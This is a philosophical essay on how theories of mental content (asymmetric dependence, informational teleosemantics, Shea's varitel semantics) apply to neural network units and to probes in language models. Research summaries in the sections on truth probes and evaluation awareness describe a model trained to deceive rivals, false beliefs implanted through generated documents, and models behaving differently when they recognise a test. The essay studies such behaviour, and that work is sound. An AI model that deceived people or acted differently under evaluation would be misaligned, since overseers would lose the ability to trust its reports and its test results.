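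Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's brain state means. This objection is mistaken about Usher's left-hand condition, because killing bees doesn't change the probability that a given bee will trigger the state. If droneflies are common enough, most activations can be errors even though bees trigger the state more reliably. The objection does apply to maxMI. Suppose a researcher cuts the 500 images of other things to 50 and the unit responds to each kind of image at the same rate as before. The average mutual information is now 0.24 bits for "dog" and 0.22 for "dog or fox", so the ranking has reversed although nothing in the network has changed.

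Another objection is that the theories count intermediate causes as represented. Activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, depends on faces only through earlier stages of vision. Its statistical link with those stages will normally be at least as strong as its link with faces, so the theories imply that it represents activity elsewhere in the brain. In a neural network, the preceding layer's activation completely determines whether the dog-and-fox unit is active, so "a preceding-layer activation of the kind that turns this unit on" scores the full 0.99 bits.

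Eliasmith responds by excluding any referent that falls under the computational description of the system. Artiga and Sebastián call this circular, because many people think computations are defined over representations, so identifying the computations would already require knowing which states represent. That objection is weaker for networks, where anyone can read the sequence of computations off the architecture without assigning content to anything. Their other objections still apply. The exclusion covers only inner states, so it still allows "dog-looking thing" as a referent, which may predict the unit's activity better than "dog" does. It also rules out by definition that any state represents another state of the same system. They point out that some theories of consciousness depend on such states, and that a definition of representation should not rule out those theories in advance.

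Usher's right-hand condition also allows only one state to represent each thing. If a visual area and an auditory area both track the path of a moving object, the one that tracks it slightly worse doesn't represent it at all. A layer with hundreds of units that respond to dogs would contain only one representation of dogs, and if directions in activation space can be vehicles, some direction would probably track dogs better than any single unit. The left-hand condition has the corresponding fault of allowing each state only one content. Rupert avoids this by letting a symbol refer to two kinds when its success rates for them are roughly equal and well above the rest. The dog-and-fox unit, with rates of 0.95 and 0.60, still means "dog". But if its rate for foxes rose to 0.94, it would mean "dog or fox", and its responses to foxes would no longer count as mistakes, even though it had become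 worse at telling the two animals apart. Artiga and Sebastián argue that statistical dependence cannot distinguish an ambiguous state from a confused one.

Artiga and Sebastián's most general objection is that the theories don't explain why a state represents anything at all. Everything with causes and effects carries information, and in any set of candidates for what a state represents, something will have the strongest link to it. This is true of every unit in a network with random weights. Artiga and Sebastián think that an account of function would have to explain why a state represents anything, and that information might then add little to the explanation.

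### Four kinds of evidence

Neuroscientists face the same choices when they argue about what a brain area represents. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence along four dimensions. Let r be the neural response, s the feature it may represent and n any other feature. The three statistical dimensions are

- sensitivity: I(s; r) / H(s)
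- specificity: I(s; r) / H(r)
- invariance: 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Each runs from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, and specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains. (In medical testing these terms are defined differently, and for this unit and dogs they would be 380/400, or 0.95, and 530/600, or 0.88.) Invariance is high if n makes little further difference to the response once s is known. The remaining dimension, functionality, is whether later processes use the information. Because use is a causal matter, Pohl and colleagues especially value experiments that interfere directly with the response.

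The dog-and-fox unit has a sensitivity of 0.58 and a specificity of 0.57 for "dog", against 0.66 and 0.66 for "dog or fox". Its response to "dog" is only moderately invariant to whether the image shows a fox (0.66), because among images without dogs the unit is active for 60 per cent of the foxes and 2 per cent of the rest. For "dog or fox" the corresponding figure is 0.84. The disjunction therefore scores higher on all three measures, but the measures can also conflict. If s has three values (dog, fox and other), specificity rises to 0.72 while sensitivity falls to 0.52. Similar conflicts arise along the visual pathway. Information about an object's category cannot increase from one stage to the next, so sensitivity is never higher at a later stage, yet later areas tend to be more specific to the category and more invariant to details such as the object's orientation.

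All these scores depend on which features the researcher includes. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not. A response that tracks only colour will appear to be sensitive to ripeness. To expose it, the researcher calculates the sensitivity with colour held fixed:

I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

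For a variety that can be ripe while still green, this ratio falls to zero, because the response does not distinguish ripe green apples from unripe ones. If colour predicted ripeness perfectly in the original variety, H(s | n) would also be zero and the ratio would be undefined, so no analysis of those apples could separate the two hypotheses. A set of images in which every dog stands on grass has the same defect, and nobody will discover it without considering grass as a possible confound.

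Pohl and colleagues do not set a minimum score for a response to represent a feature, or rank one combination of scores above another as evidence. They also do not expect perfect scores. People who are bad at identifying trees may often be wrong when they think a tree is a beech. Their representation therefore has low sensitivity to species, but species may still be the feature to which it is most sensitive.

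### Cut-offs and degrees

Some cut-offs have a rationale. Zero is a natural boundary for the pointwise measure because it separates signals that raise a probability from signals that lower it, but under this cut-off the dog-and-fox unit carries positive information about foxes. A cut-off of one half requires a probability of "more likely than not", which the unit meets for dogs, at 0.84. With ten times as many foxes, only 380 of its 990 activations (38 per cent) would come from dogs, and the unit would fail the standard even though it had not changed. The dronefly case also suggests that this standard is wrong, because a state can mean "bee" when most of the insects that trigger it are flies.

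A better-motivated threshold comes from the harm that errors cause. Rupert discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that the kind of reliability an animal needs depends on what is at stake. When food is scarce and attacking the wrong animal does no harm, many false alarms are tolerable, but when attacking the wrong animal is deadly, something close to a guarantee is needed. In the standard calculation, acting on a signal is worthwhile when the probability of the target exceeds c/(b + c), where c is the loss from acting wrongly and b is the loss from missing a real target. If the losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the dog-and-fox unit passes. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 0.9 and the unit fails. This threshold is principled, but it comes from the task rather than the statistics, and it determines when to act on a signal whose meaning is already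 settled.

In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) treat hypotheses about meaning as statistical models, so they can use the Akaike Information Criterion. This criterion rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter, so it needs no arbitrary threshold. In a simple application to the dog-and-fox unit, a model with one response rate for dogs and another for everything else scores 595, where lower is better. Grouping the foxes with the dogs gives 469, and giving dogs, foxes and other things a rate each gives 397. This last model accurately describes how the unit responds, but it doesn't specify which responses are mistakes.

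If no cut-off works, perhaps content is a matter of degree, as carrying information, sensitivity, specificity and invariance are. But saying that the unit represents dogs to degree 0.58 doesn't settle whether its response to a particular fox is false, and an explanation that appeals to misrepresentation has to settle that. Another possibility is to put the degree inside the content, so that the active unit means "there is an 84 per cent chance of a dog". A single fox doesn't make that false, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of an 84 per cent chance of rain. The unit could still be wrong over many images, though not about any one of them. For example, if the later layers kept treating its activity as an 84 per cent chance of a dog in a wildlife park where the true figure was 38 per cent, they would be badly calibrated.

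## The disjunction problem in trained networks

The dog-and-fox unit scores higher for "dog" on one statistical measure and for "dog or fox" on another. Fodor thought a better measure would not settle such cases. In his view, any theory that derives content from causes or correlations turns a mistake about one thing into a correct response to a broader class of things. He set out this disjunction problem in 1984 and published versions of his own solution in 1987 and 1990.

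### The argument

Cummins reconstructs the argument in *Covariance II*. Applied to the dog-and-fox unit, it runs as follows.

1. A state's content is whatever reliably causes it.
2. Some foxes reliably activate the unit.
3. So the unit's content includes those foxes.
4. So the unit's response to one of those foxes is correct.
5. The same reasoning applies to anything else that activates the unit.
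6. So the unit never misrepresents anything.

Anyone who thinks states can misrepresent has to reject or qualify the first premise. Replacing "causes it" with "correlates with it" doesn't change the argument. One could instead deny the second premise because foxes activate the unit only at odd angles or in poor light. Cummins replies that any cause is reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail. This is literally true of a trained network, since its weights no longer change and the same fox photograph activates the unit every time.

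The argument raises three doubts about the unit, and each needs different evidence. One is whether the unit represents only dogs or both dogs and foxes. A researcher can show the unit both animals and record every response, so the only open question is which responses are mistakes.

It is also unclear whether the unit represents dogs or the pixels that dogs produce. Pixels, like the preceding layer's activation, come between dogs and the unit in the causal chain, so they always predict the unit's activity at least as well as dogs do. For a language model, the equivalent of pixels is tokens, the pieces of words that it reads.

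It is still unclear whether the activation represents dogs or something that always appears with dogs in the data. If every dog in the photographs stands on grass, for example, the activation may represent grass. Only new photographs that show dogs without grass, or grass without dogs, can distinguish the two.

A theory of content has to exclude some causes from a representation's content without counting their effects as misrepresentations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of asking someone what kind of animal is named Fido. The question makes the person think of dogs without believing anything false. Similarly, a prompt about throwing sticks in the park might activate a language model's "dog" direction, and few people would call that an error.

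### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution is that wrong causes depend on the right one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, a state means *dog* if it meets three conditions:

- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if the other thing did not.
- This dependence holds at a single time, not just in the history of how the state developed.

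A "law" here is a regularity that holds other things being equal, like the laws of geology. The proposal fits the ordinary case well. Foxes make people think "dog" because they look like dogs. Someone who learns to tell them apart stops thinking "dog" on seeing a fox but still thinks it on seeing a dog.

The last condition, that only present dispositions count, however the system acquired them, excludes conditioned responses. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food does, but salivation doesn't mean *food*. Fodor also uses this condition to answer an objection from Cummins, who imagines a girl who learns to catch mice by practising on shrews. Her tribe needs mice for a potion, but they are so rare that she has never seen one. She would not have practised on shrews if the tribe didn't need mice, and she would not respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Neither her response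 to mice nor her response to shrews is more basic, yet Cummins thinks her internal state means *mouse*. Engineers produce the same pattern when they train a network on drawings of dogs because they have too few photographs. Cummins finds Fodor's reply rather ad hoc.

Another objection is that electrodes can produce almost any brain state, whether or not dogs also cause it, so hardly any state meets the second condition. The same objection applies to networks, because researchers routinely overwrite a unit's value. It is weaker there, though, because a defender can restrict the theory to causes that arrive through the input, and a network's input has a clear boundary.

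The theory does worse with pixels. If dogs changed their appearance, they would stop activating the unit, but the old dog pictures would still activate it. If those pictures stopped activating the unit, dogs would stop too. The unit's connection to dogs therefore depends on its connection to the pictures, but not the reverse, and the theory implies that the unit represents the pictures. In practice, many different pictures of dogs activate the unit, and breaking the connection with any one of them leaves the others intact, so no connection is fundamental and the theory assigns the unit no content.

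Critics also ask why foxes should affect the state only because dogs do. The natural answer, that people mistake foxes for dogs, already assumes what the state means. For a network, training can explain the dependence without mentioning meaning. Training on dogs connected the unit to certain features, such as pointed muzzles, and foxes share some of them.

According to Cummins, however, a shared route doesn't make the dependence asymmetric. Suppose shrews trigger someone's "mouse" symbol because they look like mice. One could break this connection by making shrews look different, which would not affect mice, or by stopping the mousy look from triggering the symbol, which would stop mice from triggering it as well. One could break the connection between mice and the symbol in the same two ways. Cummins argues that the asymmetry appears only if one breaks the shrew connection in the first way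 and the mouse connection in the second.

Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, makes a similar point about which imaginary situations are closest to the real one. Fodor must deny that if pictures of cats didn't make people say "cat", cats wouldn't either. But perhaps the most likely situation in which pictures don't prompt the word is one where most people don't know what cats look like, and then most cats wouldn't prompt it either. Putnam allows that Fodor might escape this case by requiring only that cats *sometimes* cause the word. He thinks "soldier" is harder, because people who pretend to be soldiers also make others say "soldier". A world in which everyone can infallibly detect the pretenders is very remote. A world where the word means something else is arguably closer, and there real soldiers wouldn't prompt it either.

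### Running the test on a network

Researchers can make the changes to a network that philosophers have to imagine. They would copy the trained network twice, alter one copy until foxes no longer activate the unit, and alter the other until dogs no longer do. They would then show dogs to the first copy and foxes to the second. If the unit means *dog*, it should still respond to dogs in the first copy and no longer respond to foxes in the second.

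Suppose a simplified unit adds up three features from the previous layer, with weights of 1.2 for a canine face, 0.4 for floppy ears and 0 for a red coat, and is active when the total exceeds 1. Dogs have the face and the ears, while foxes have the face and the coat, so both activate the unit.

| Change to the weights | Total for dogs | Total for foxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 (active) | 1.2 (active) |
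| To stop foxes: face 1.1, coat −0.1 | 1.5 (active) | 1.0 (inactive) |
| To stop dogs: face 0.9, ears 0.1 | 1.0 (inactive) | 0.9 (inactive) |
| To stop dogs: ears −0.2 | 1.0 (inactive) | 1.2 (active) |

If the size of a change is the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new, the second and third rows show the smallest changes that work. They produce the asymmetry Fodor needs, because the response to dogs survives the loss of the response to foxes, but not the reverse. The same rule produced both changes, so Cummins was wrong to suspect that asymmetry always requires two rules.

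The result depends on how the size of a change is measured. The change in the bottom row alters only one weight and leaves the response to foxes untouched. If the smallest change is the one that least disturbs the unit's other responses, this is the better way to stop the unit responding to dogs. The response to foxes then doesn't depend on the response to dogs, and the unit's content is "dog or fox". Counting altered weights doesn't settle which change is smallest, because lowering the face weight alone to 0.6 would stop the responses to both dogs and foxes.

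Retraining the network instead of editing it by hand still involves this choice, but makes it less obvious. If engineers relabel the dogs as "not dog" and train this unit on those pictures alone, the usual training method changes the face and ear weights equally, as in the third row. But engineers often mix in old examples to preserve a network's other abilities. If those examples include foxes that should still activate the unit, training will favour a result like the one in the bottom row.

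Even the result that suits Fodor arises because dogs exceed the threshold by more than foxes do. The margins are 0.6 and 0.2, so a change large enough to stop dogs also stops foxes. Suppose that plush toys have the canine face and also button eyes, and exceed the threshold by 1.4. By the straight-line measure, stopping the toys would stop dogs, but stopping dogs would not stop the toys, so the unit would mean *plush toy*. Under this measure, asymmetric dependence also selects the cause with the strongest link to the unit, so it has the same trouble with very effective impostors as the statistical theories.

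Some units, which interpretability researchers call polysemantic, respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and to car bonnets through entirely separate features. Removing either response leaves the other intact, whichever of these measures one uses. Cummins notes that when neither connection depends on the other, Fodor's theory assigns the disjunction, so the unit would mean "dog or car bonnet" and both responses would be correct. A more natural conclusion may be that the unit is the wrong vehicle, and that some direction across several units responds to dogs and not to cars. Asymmetric dependence cannot help find that direction, because it applies only once someone has chosen a vehicle.

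### Probes for truth

Researchers face the same problem when they name what a probe has found. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small networks to separate true from false statements using a language model's activations, and Marks and Tegmark argued that a linear probe could do so consistently across topics. Much of this work used simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. True statements of this kind are usually also ones that people commonly assert and ones to which a language model assigns high probability as text. A probe that separates true from false statements might therefore be tracking truth, common assertion or probability.

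Later papers use the label "truth" more cautiously. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical combinations of them, but suggests that the probes capture the overlap between widely accepted belief and fact. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the encoded "truth" as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data.

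Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how far probes' separation of true from false statements depends on familiar wording. They rewrote statements with typing errors, unusual word order or added punctuation, and trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guesswork). On simple statements, the AUC for one Llama model started at 0.96 or above and fell as the wording became less likely. But translation into French or Spanish also lowered the AUC sharply, without making the text measurably less likely, so the results don't show that the probes were reading likelihood itself. They are at least as consistent with the model recognising facts best in familiar wording as with the probes detecting likely text.

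A more direct test is to make a falsehood common in the training text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Truth probes trained on unrelated general knowledge then mostly classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity.

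The probed state now misrepresents the claim about cakes if it means "true", but it is correct if it means "asserted in the training text". The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the second reading, because a persuasive system prompt had much the same effect on the probes without changing the training text. One could make the state correct again by widening its content to "asserted in the training text or the prompt", which is the move Fodor described. The probe also did not simply track which claims the model would defend when challenged, since prompted models often abandoned the false claim, whereas models trained on the documents mostly kept it.

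Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, though not the most plausible ones. But it seems to have relied partly on how normal a text was, and the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. So although this probe was better at detecting implanted falsehoods, it may not have isolated truth any better.

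Two studies from 2026 bear on the "commonly asserted" reading of truth probes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a truth probe with a probe that separates what people of a past era believed from what they would have rejected. The two directions are almost at right angles, so the truth probe doesn't pick out what was believed in a past era, though it might still pick out what people assert now. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when a statement's truth depends on intermediate calculations. A probe for common assertion would also fail there, since few people have asserted the answer to an arbitrary calculation, but so would a probe for truth if the model hadn't worked out the answer.

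Another way to tell whether a probe detects truth or likely text is to test it on statements that are neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) requires a valid probe to abstain on these statements. A probe that detects likely text need not abstain, because nonsense and fiction can be likely as text.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem clearly with an artificial game in which models are given a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. With rivals, the two are always opposite. When such a probe was tested on a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, it scored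 an AUC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals. It had ranked those conversations almost perfectly in reverse order, so it scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Someone who believed it was a truth probe might wrongly conclude from the low score that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit with an AUC of 1.000. However, it had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have been reading a copy of the bit, which the prompt stated. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained only on conversations with allies recovered the true bit with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The training labels did not determine what the probe's score represented, and this differed between models.

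### Probes for being tested

Safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved better when it recognised a test, so researchers have tried to detect that recognition from activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) uses the average difference between activations in testing and deployment contexts as a probe direction. It compares this probe with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. These comparisons address some rival explanations, but the probe could still be detecting the distinctive layout that test questions tend to have, such as four lettered answers.

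Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied layout and context separately. The ordinary test prompts came from standard benchmarks, and the ordinary deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chatbot conversations. Devbunova had another model rewrite deployment prompts as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark, as test prompts in conversational form. Devbunova then trained one linear probe on only the two ordinary groups and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of each group that each probe classified as tests.

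| Prompts | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Dialogue lines from MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' prompts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' prompts in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe was tracking layout. Rewriting users' prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect, so formality was not the cue. Devbunova interprets the second probe as having learned to distinguish testing from deployment, but the data allow a more mundane explanation. Both groups of deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, and the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test. If the probe had instead learned to detect prompts that didn't come from ShareGPT, that would explain the second column about as well.

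Another approach keeps the task identical and changes only the words around it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 probe directions for each model. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, scores rose with model size for 21 directions and fell for 15. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes the opposite trends in two published studies. If all the directions represented being tested, the wording should have mattered little.

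The directions also differed. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.37 when the wording differed and 0.9995 when only the tasks differed. About 27 per cent of the variation in direction was common to all the wordings, so there may still be something general to find. The prompts used to score the probes are also a weak point, because a classifier that only counted words separated tests from deployment with an AUC of 0.993. Noël concludes that the method is unreliable, not that models lack a representation of being tested.

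Matching prompts more closely leaves fewer alternative explanations of what a probe's direction represents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, and tests it on four separate datasets. Prompt length and layout are therefore unlikely to explain the difference within each pair. But one prompt in each pair still contains words that indicate a test, so the direction might represent talk of benchmarks rather than the model being tested. One could separate these two readings by running the probe on students' requests for help with writing a benchmark, which use those words without testing the model, and on well-disguised tests, which avoid them.

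### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Suppose that altering a photograph of a cat in this way activates a dog unit. The response is an error if the unit means *dog*, but correct if the unit means "contains a certain pattern of pixels" and the altered photograph contains that pattern.

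The second answer has substance if the pattern also occurs in ordinary photographs of dogs and helps the network recognise them, because the unit would then be responding to a real regularity that people don't see. There is a similar dispute over whether a frog's brain represents flies or black dots. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes point out that a mechanism for detecting black dots would feed a frog just as one for detecting flies would, since flies look like black dots. But the pattern's usefulness doesn't show that it is what the unit represents. A doctor may use a rash to diagnose measles, but the diagnosis is still about measles, so it is wrong if the patient has painted on the spots.

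Asymmetric dependence gives no stable answer here. Engineers can retrain a network on altered cats labeled "cat" until those pictures no longer activate the dog unit, while most dogs still do. If removing the response to dogs also removed the response to the altered cats, the unit would mean *dog* and the altered cats would be errors. But an attacker who can inspect the new weights can usually find a new alteration that activates the unit. So the unit's response to particular altered cats may depend on its response to dogs, but the possibility of altering some cat to activate it does not. In that respect, the attack is like activating the unit with an electrode, but it works through the input, so restricting the theory to inputs doesn't exclude it.

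### Disjunctive contents

Landau and Keren trace their objection to the Platonic representation hypothesis to the disjunction problem, which they think no measure based on covariance can solve. Such a measure cannot pick out the errors, because the mistaken responses are part of the pattern being measured. Gröger and colleagues later found that larger models offer more accidental correlations, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared after they controlled for this. Landau and Keren see this as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, but it is a separate problem. Better statistics can remove accidental correlations, but the unit's response to foxes is not accidental, and more data would only measure it more precisely.

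One reply is that some states do have disjunctive contents. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A network for a wildlife camera might have the job of reporting any dog or fox, and a unit that responded to both would be working perfectly. The reply is right about such cases, so banning disjunctions can't solve the disjunction problem. But the measures are still inadequate, because a kennel's network for finding dogs could contain a unit with the same table of responses. Responding to a fox would be correct for the wildlife camera and a false alarm for the kennel, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two cases. Landau and Keren therefore look for content in a state's function and in how later parts of the system use it.

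## Training as the source of an activation's function

In informational teleosemantics, as in Dretske's 1988 theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function. For a neural network, content depends on the job engineers trained it to do, which differs between the kennel's network and the wildlife camera's.

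### Functions from selection

Most versions derive functions from history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a part's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured parts of that type. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because selection favoured pineal glands for doing so.

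Not every effect that explains why something persists is a function. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z. But if a man grips a live pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through him, and Wright's proposal makes that its function. Later versions usually require selection, though not necessarily natural selection. Dretske appealed to conditioning and David Papineau to learning. Justin Garson would count any process that retains some structures rather than others, even if nothing reproduces, which makes it easier to include the training of a network.

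Producer-based theories explain what a state represents by the mechanism that produces it. In Karen Neander's theory, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a perceptual state has the function of being reliably produced by a particular feature, and it represents that feature. The state that makes a toad snap at flies therefore represents small, dark, moving objects. Ruth Millikan's theory is consumer-based, so what a state represents depends on how it is used. The state represents what the world must be like for that use to succeed in the normal way. Snapping feeds the toad only if the object is food, so the state represents food. A toad that snaps at a moving scrap of card makes a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

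The two approaches can also give different results for the dog-and-fox unit. If training shaped the unit to respond to pointed muzzles, but later layers use it to determine whether the network reports a dog, its response to a fox may be correct under a producer-based theory but is an error under a consumer-based one. However, an activation rarely has one obvious consumer, because many later components may use it for different purposes.

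### Shea's varitel semantics

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) does without a special consumer and starts from what the whole system does. An output is a *task function* if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances.
- Some process has stabilised it, or someone designed the system to produce it. The stabilising processes are natural selection, learning from feedback and, for organisms only, contribution to the individual's survival.

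An output is stabilised if the system tends to produce it now partly because of what similar outputs led to in the past. A component of the system represents a condition if it carries correlational information about that condition and the correlation directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

Shea illustrates this with a device that moves along a track to a charging point. One register correlates with the device's position and another with the charger's location. The device subtracts one from the other and sets its speed by the difference, so it reaches the charger from any starting point. If the light fades along the track, the first register also correlates with brightness. But brightness explains the device's success only because it varies with position, so the first register represents position. When noise disturbs that register and the device stops short, the register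 has misrepresented the device's position, which explains the failure.

Shea's theory only requires the correlation to be strong enough to explain why the behaviour became stable. A unit that was never more than 84 per cent reliable can therefore represent dogs on his theory, although it could not acquire the function of indicating dogs on Dretske's 1988 theory.

Shea also offers a fallible test for content, based on which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger. Suppose the kennel's and the wildlife camera's networks were trained on the same 1,000 images, with only dogs labelled as targets for the kennel and both dogs and foxes for the camera. If each network reports a target exactly when the unit is active, its accuracy is as follows.

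| | Kennel (find dogs) | Wildlife camera (find dogs and foxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit as it is | 91% | 93% |
| Unit that tracks dogs perfectly | 100% | 90% |
| Unit that tracks "dog or fox" perfectly | 90% | 100% |

The test selects "dog" for the kennel and "dog or fox" for the camera, so only the kennel's unit misrepresents a fox.

In a real network, what a unit represents also depends on the other units. Suppose a later layer in the kennel's network subtracts the activity of a unit that responds to red coats. The network can then reject foxes even though they activate the first unit, and that unit may represent "dog or fox" as a step towards finding dogs. Shea allows for this by requiring the correlations to explain the system's success through the procedure it actually carries out.

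### What gradient descent stabilises

Harding, who applies varitel semantics to language models, treats a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. For an artificial network, the training loss is an obvious candidate for that measure. At each step of training, a program computes the loss L on a batch of examples and moves every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

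w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The weights persist from one step to the next, while the network computes new activations for each batch. Training therefore stabilises a disposition to produce certain activations for certain inputs, and a single activation has a function only as an exercise of that disposition. Millikan makes a similar point about honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to nectar. A dance at an angle no bee has used before still has the function of sending bees in the corresponding direction, because selection favoured the general rule. Likewise, an activation caused by a new photograph can have a function.

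The arithmetic shows how training can favour a response to dogs and not to foxes. Suppose the kennel's unit adds up inputs for muzzles and red coats, and contributes to the network's "dog" score through a weight v. While the unit is active, one image changes each incoming weight by an amount proportional to

η (y − p) v x

where y is 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 otherwise, p is the probability the network gave to "dog", and x is the strength of the feature. Let v be 1. Suppose all the dogs and foxes have muzzles, only the foxes have red coats, the other images have neither, and the network currently gives every dog and fox a probability of 0.6. The 400 dogs push the muzzle weight up by 400 × 0.4 = 160 units of η, and the 100 foxes push it down by 100 × 0.6 = 60. The muzzle weight therefore rises by 100 units, while the red-coat weight falls by 60.

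If training stops before the red-coat weight has fallen far enough, foxes will still activate the unit. But the unit responds to dogs because that response reduced the loss, and to foxes even though that response increased it. This difference makes the response to a fox an error, and a table of the unit's responses would not show it. A unit has a function only if training favoured what it does, so the theory, unlike the strongest-link theories, doesn't give every unit in a random network a content.

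It is debatable whether this process is selection. Goldstein and Levinstein call it artificial selection, because weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also classifies gradient descent as cumulative selection, but raises the objection that its variation is not completely random, since the gradient biases each change. Gradient descent also usually adjusts a single network instead of trying several and discarding the worse ones. This matters to theories that define function by selection among variants, but less to Shea's, which requires only learning in which the results of earlier outputs explain the present disposition.

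### Where the loss makes no difference

Suppose that every dog in the training set is on a leash and no other image contains a leash. The labels "dog" and "leash" then produce the same list of ones and zeros. For any setting of the weights, both sets of labels give the same loss and therefore the same gradient, so training a network to find leashes produces the same network as training it to find dogs. Nobody could tell from the record of weight changes which of the two the training favoured.

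*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts that Fodor made this complaint about biological functions. It is central to the dispute over whether frogs represent flies or black dots. Shea answers that the frog's behaviour became stable because the things it caught were nutritious, not because they were dark. He accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The device's register may represent the location of a charger or of a place worth reaching, and the system is too simple to settle which.

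The answer is harder to apply to the leashes, because neither dogs nor leashes directly change the weights. The training program compares the network's output with a label, and the label is the same in either case. The labels arguably depended on the dogs, since the labellers would have marked a dog without a leash as a dog. That is a good reason to describe the network's task as finding dogs, but it relies on what the labellers had in mind, so it cannot be part of a theory that explains representation without presupposing any. Shea accepts functions that come from a designer's intentions, but excludes them from his account of the origin of content.

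A unit in a network trained to find dogs may respond only to leashes. On a producer-based theory, the unit could then count as representing leashes. Shea's theory favours dogs as the content, since responding to leashes helps with the task only because leashes accompany dogs. If the unit did not respond to a dog without a leash, that would be an error on Shea's theory but correct on the producer-based one.

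### Text, the world and successive training stages

Language models raise a similar problem on a larger scale, since many train only on text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's account of stabilisation to two stages of their training. In the first, the model predicts the next token and the loss depends on which token came next in the text, so a false continuation incurs no penalty if it is the one in the text. Williams concludes that this stage gives the model the task of producing probable text.

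Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

The second stage often uses human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that this stage can give the model the task of answering truthfully, because raters may prefer an answer for being honest or helpful.

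The two stages differ less sharply than this suggests. Raters sometimes prefer a false answer that looks right, and the training program rewards it. Truth influences their preferences, but it also influences the text in the first stage, since people mostly write "Warsaw" because it is Poland's capital. Feedback may make truth matter more, but truth itself doesn't set the loss or the reward in either stage.

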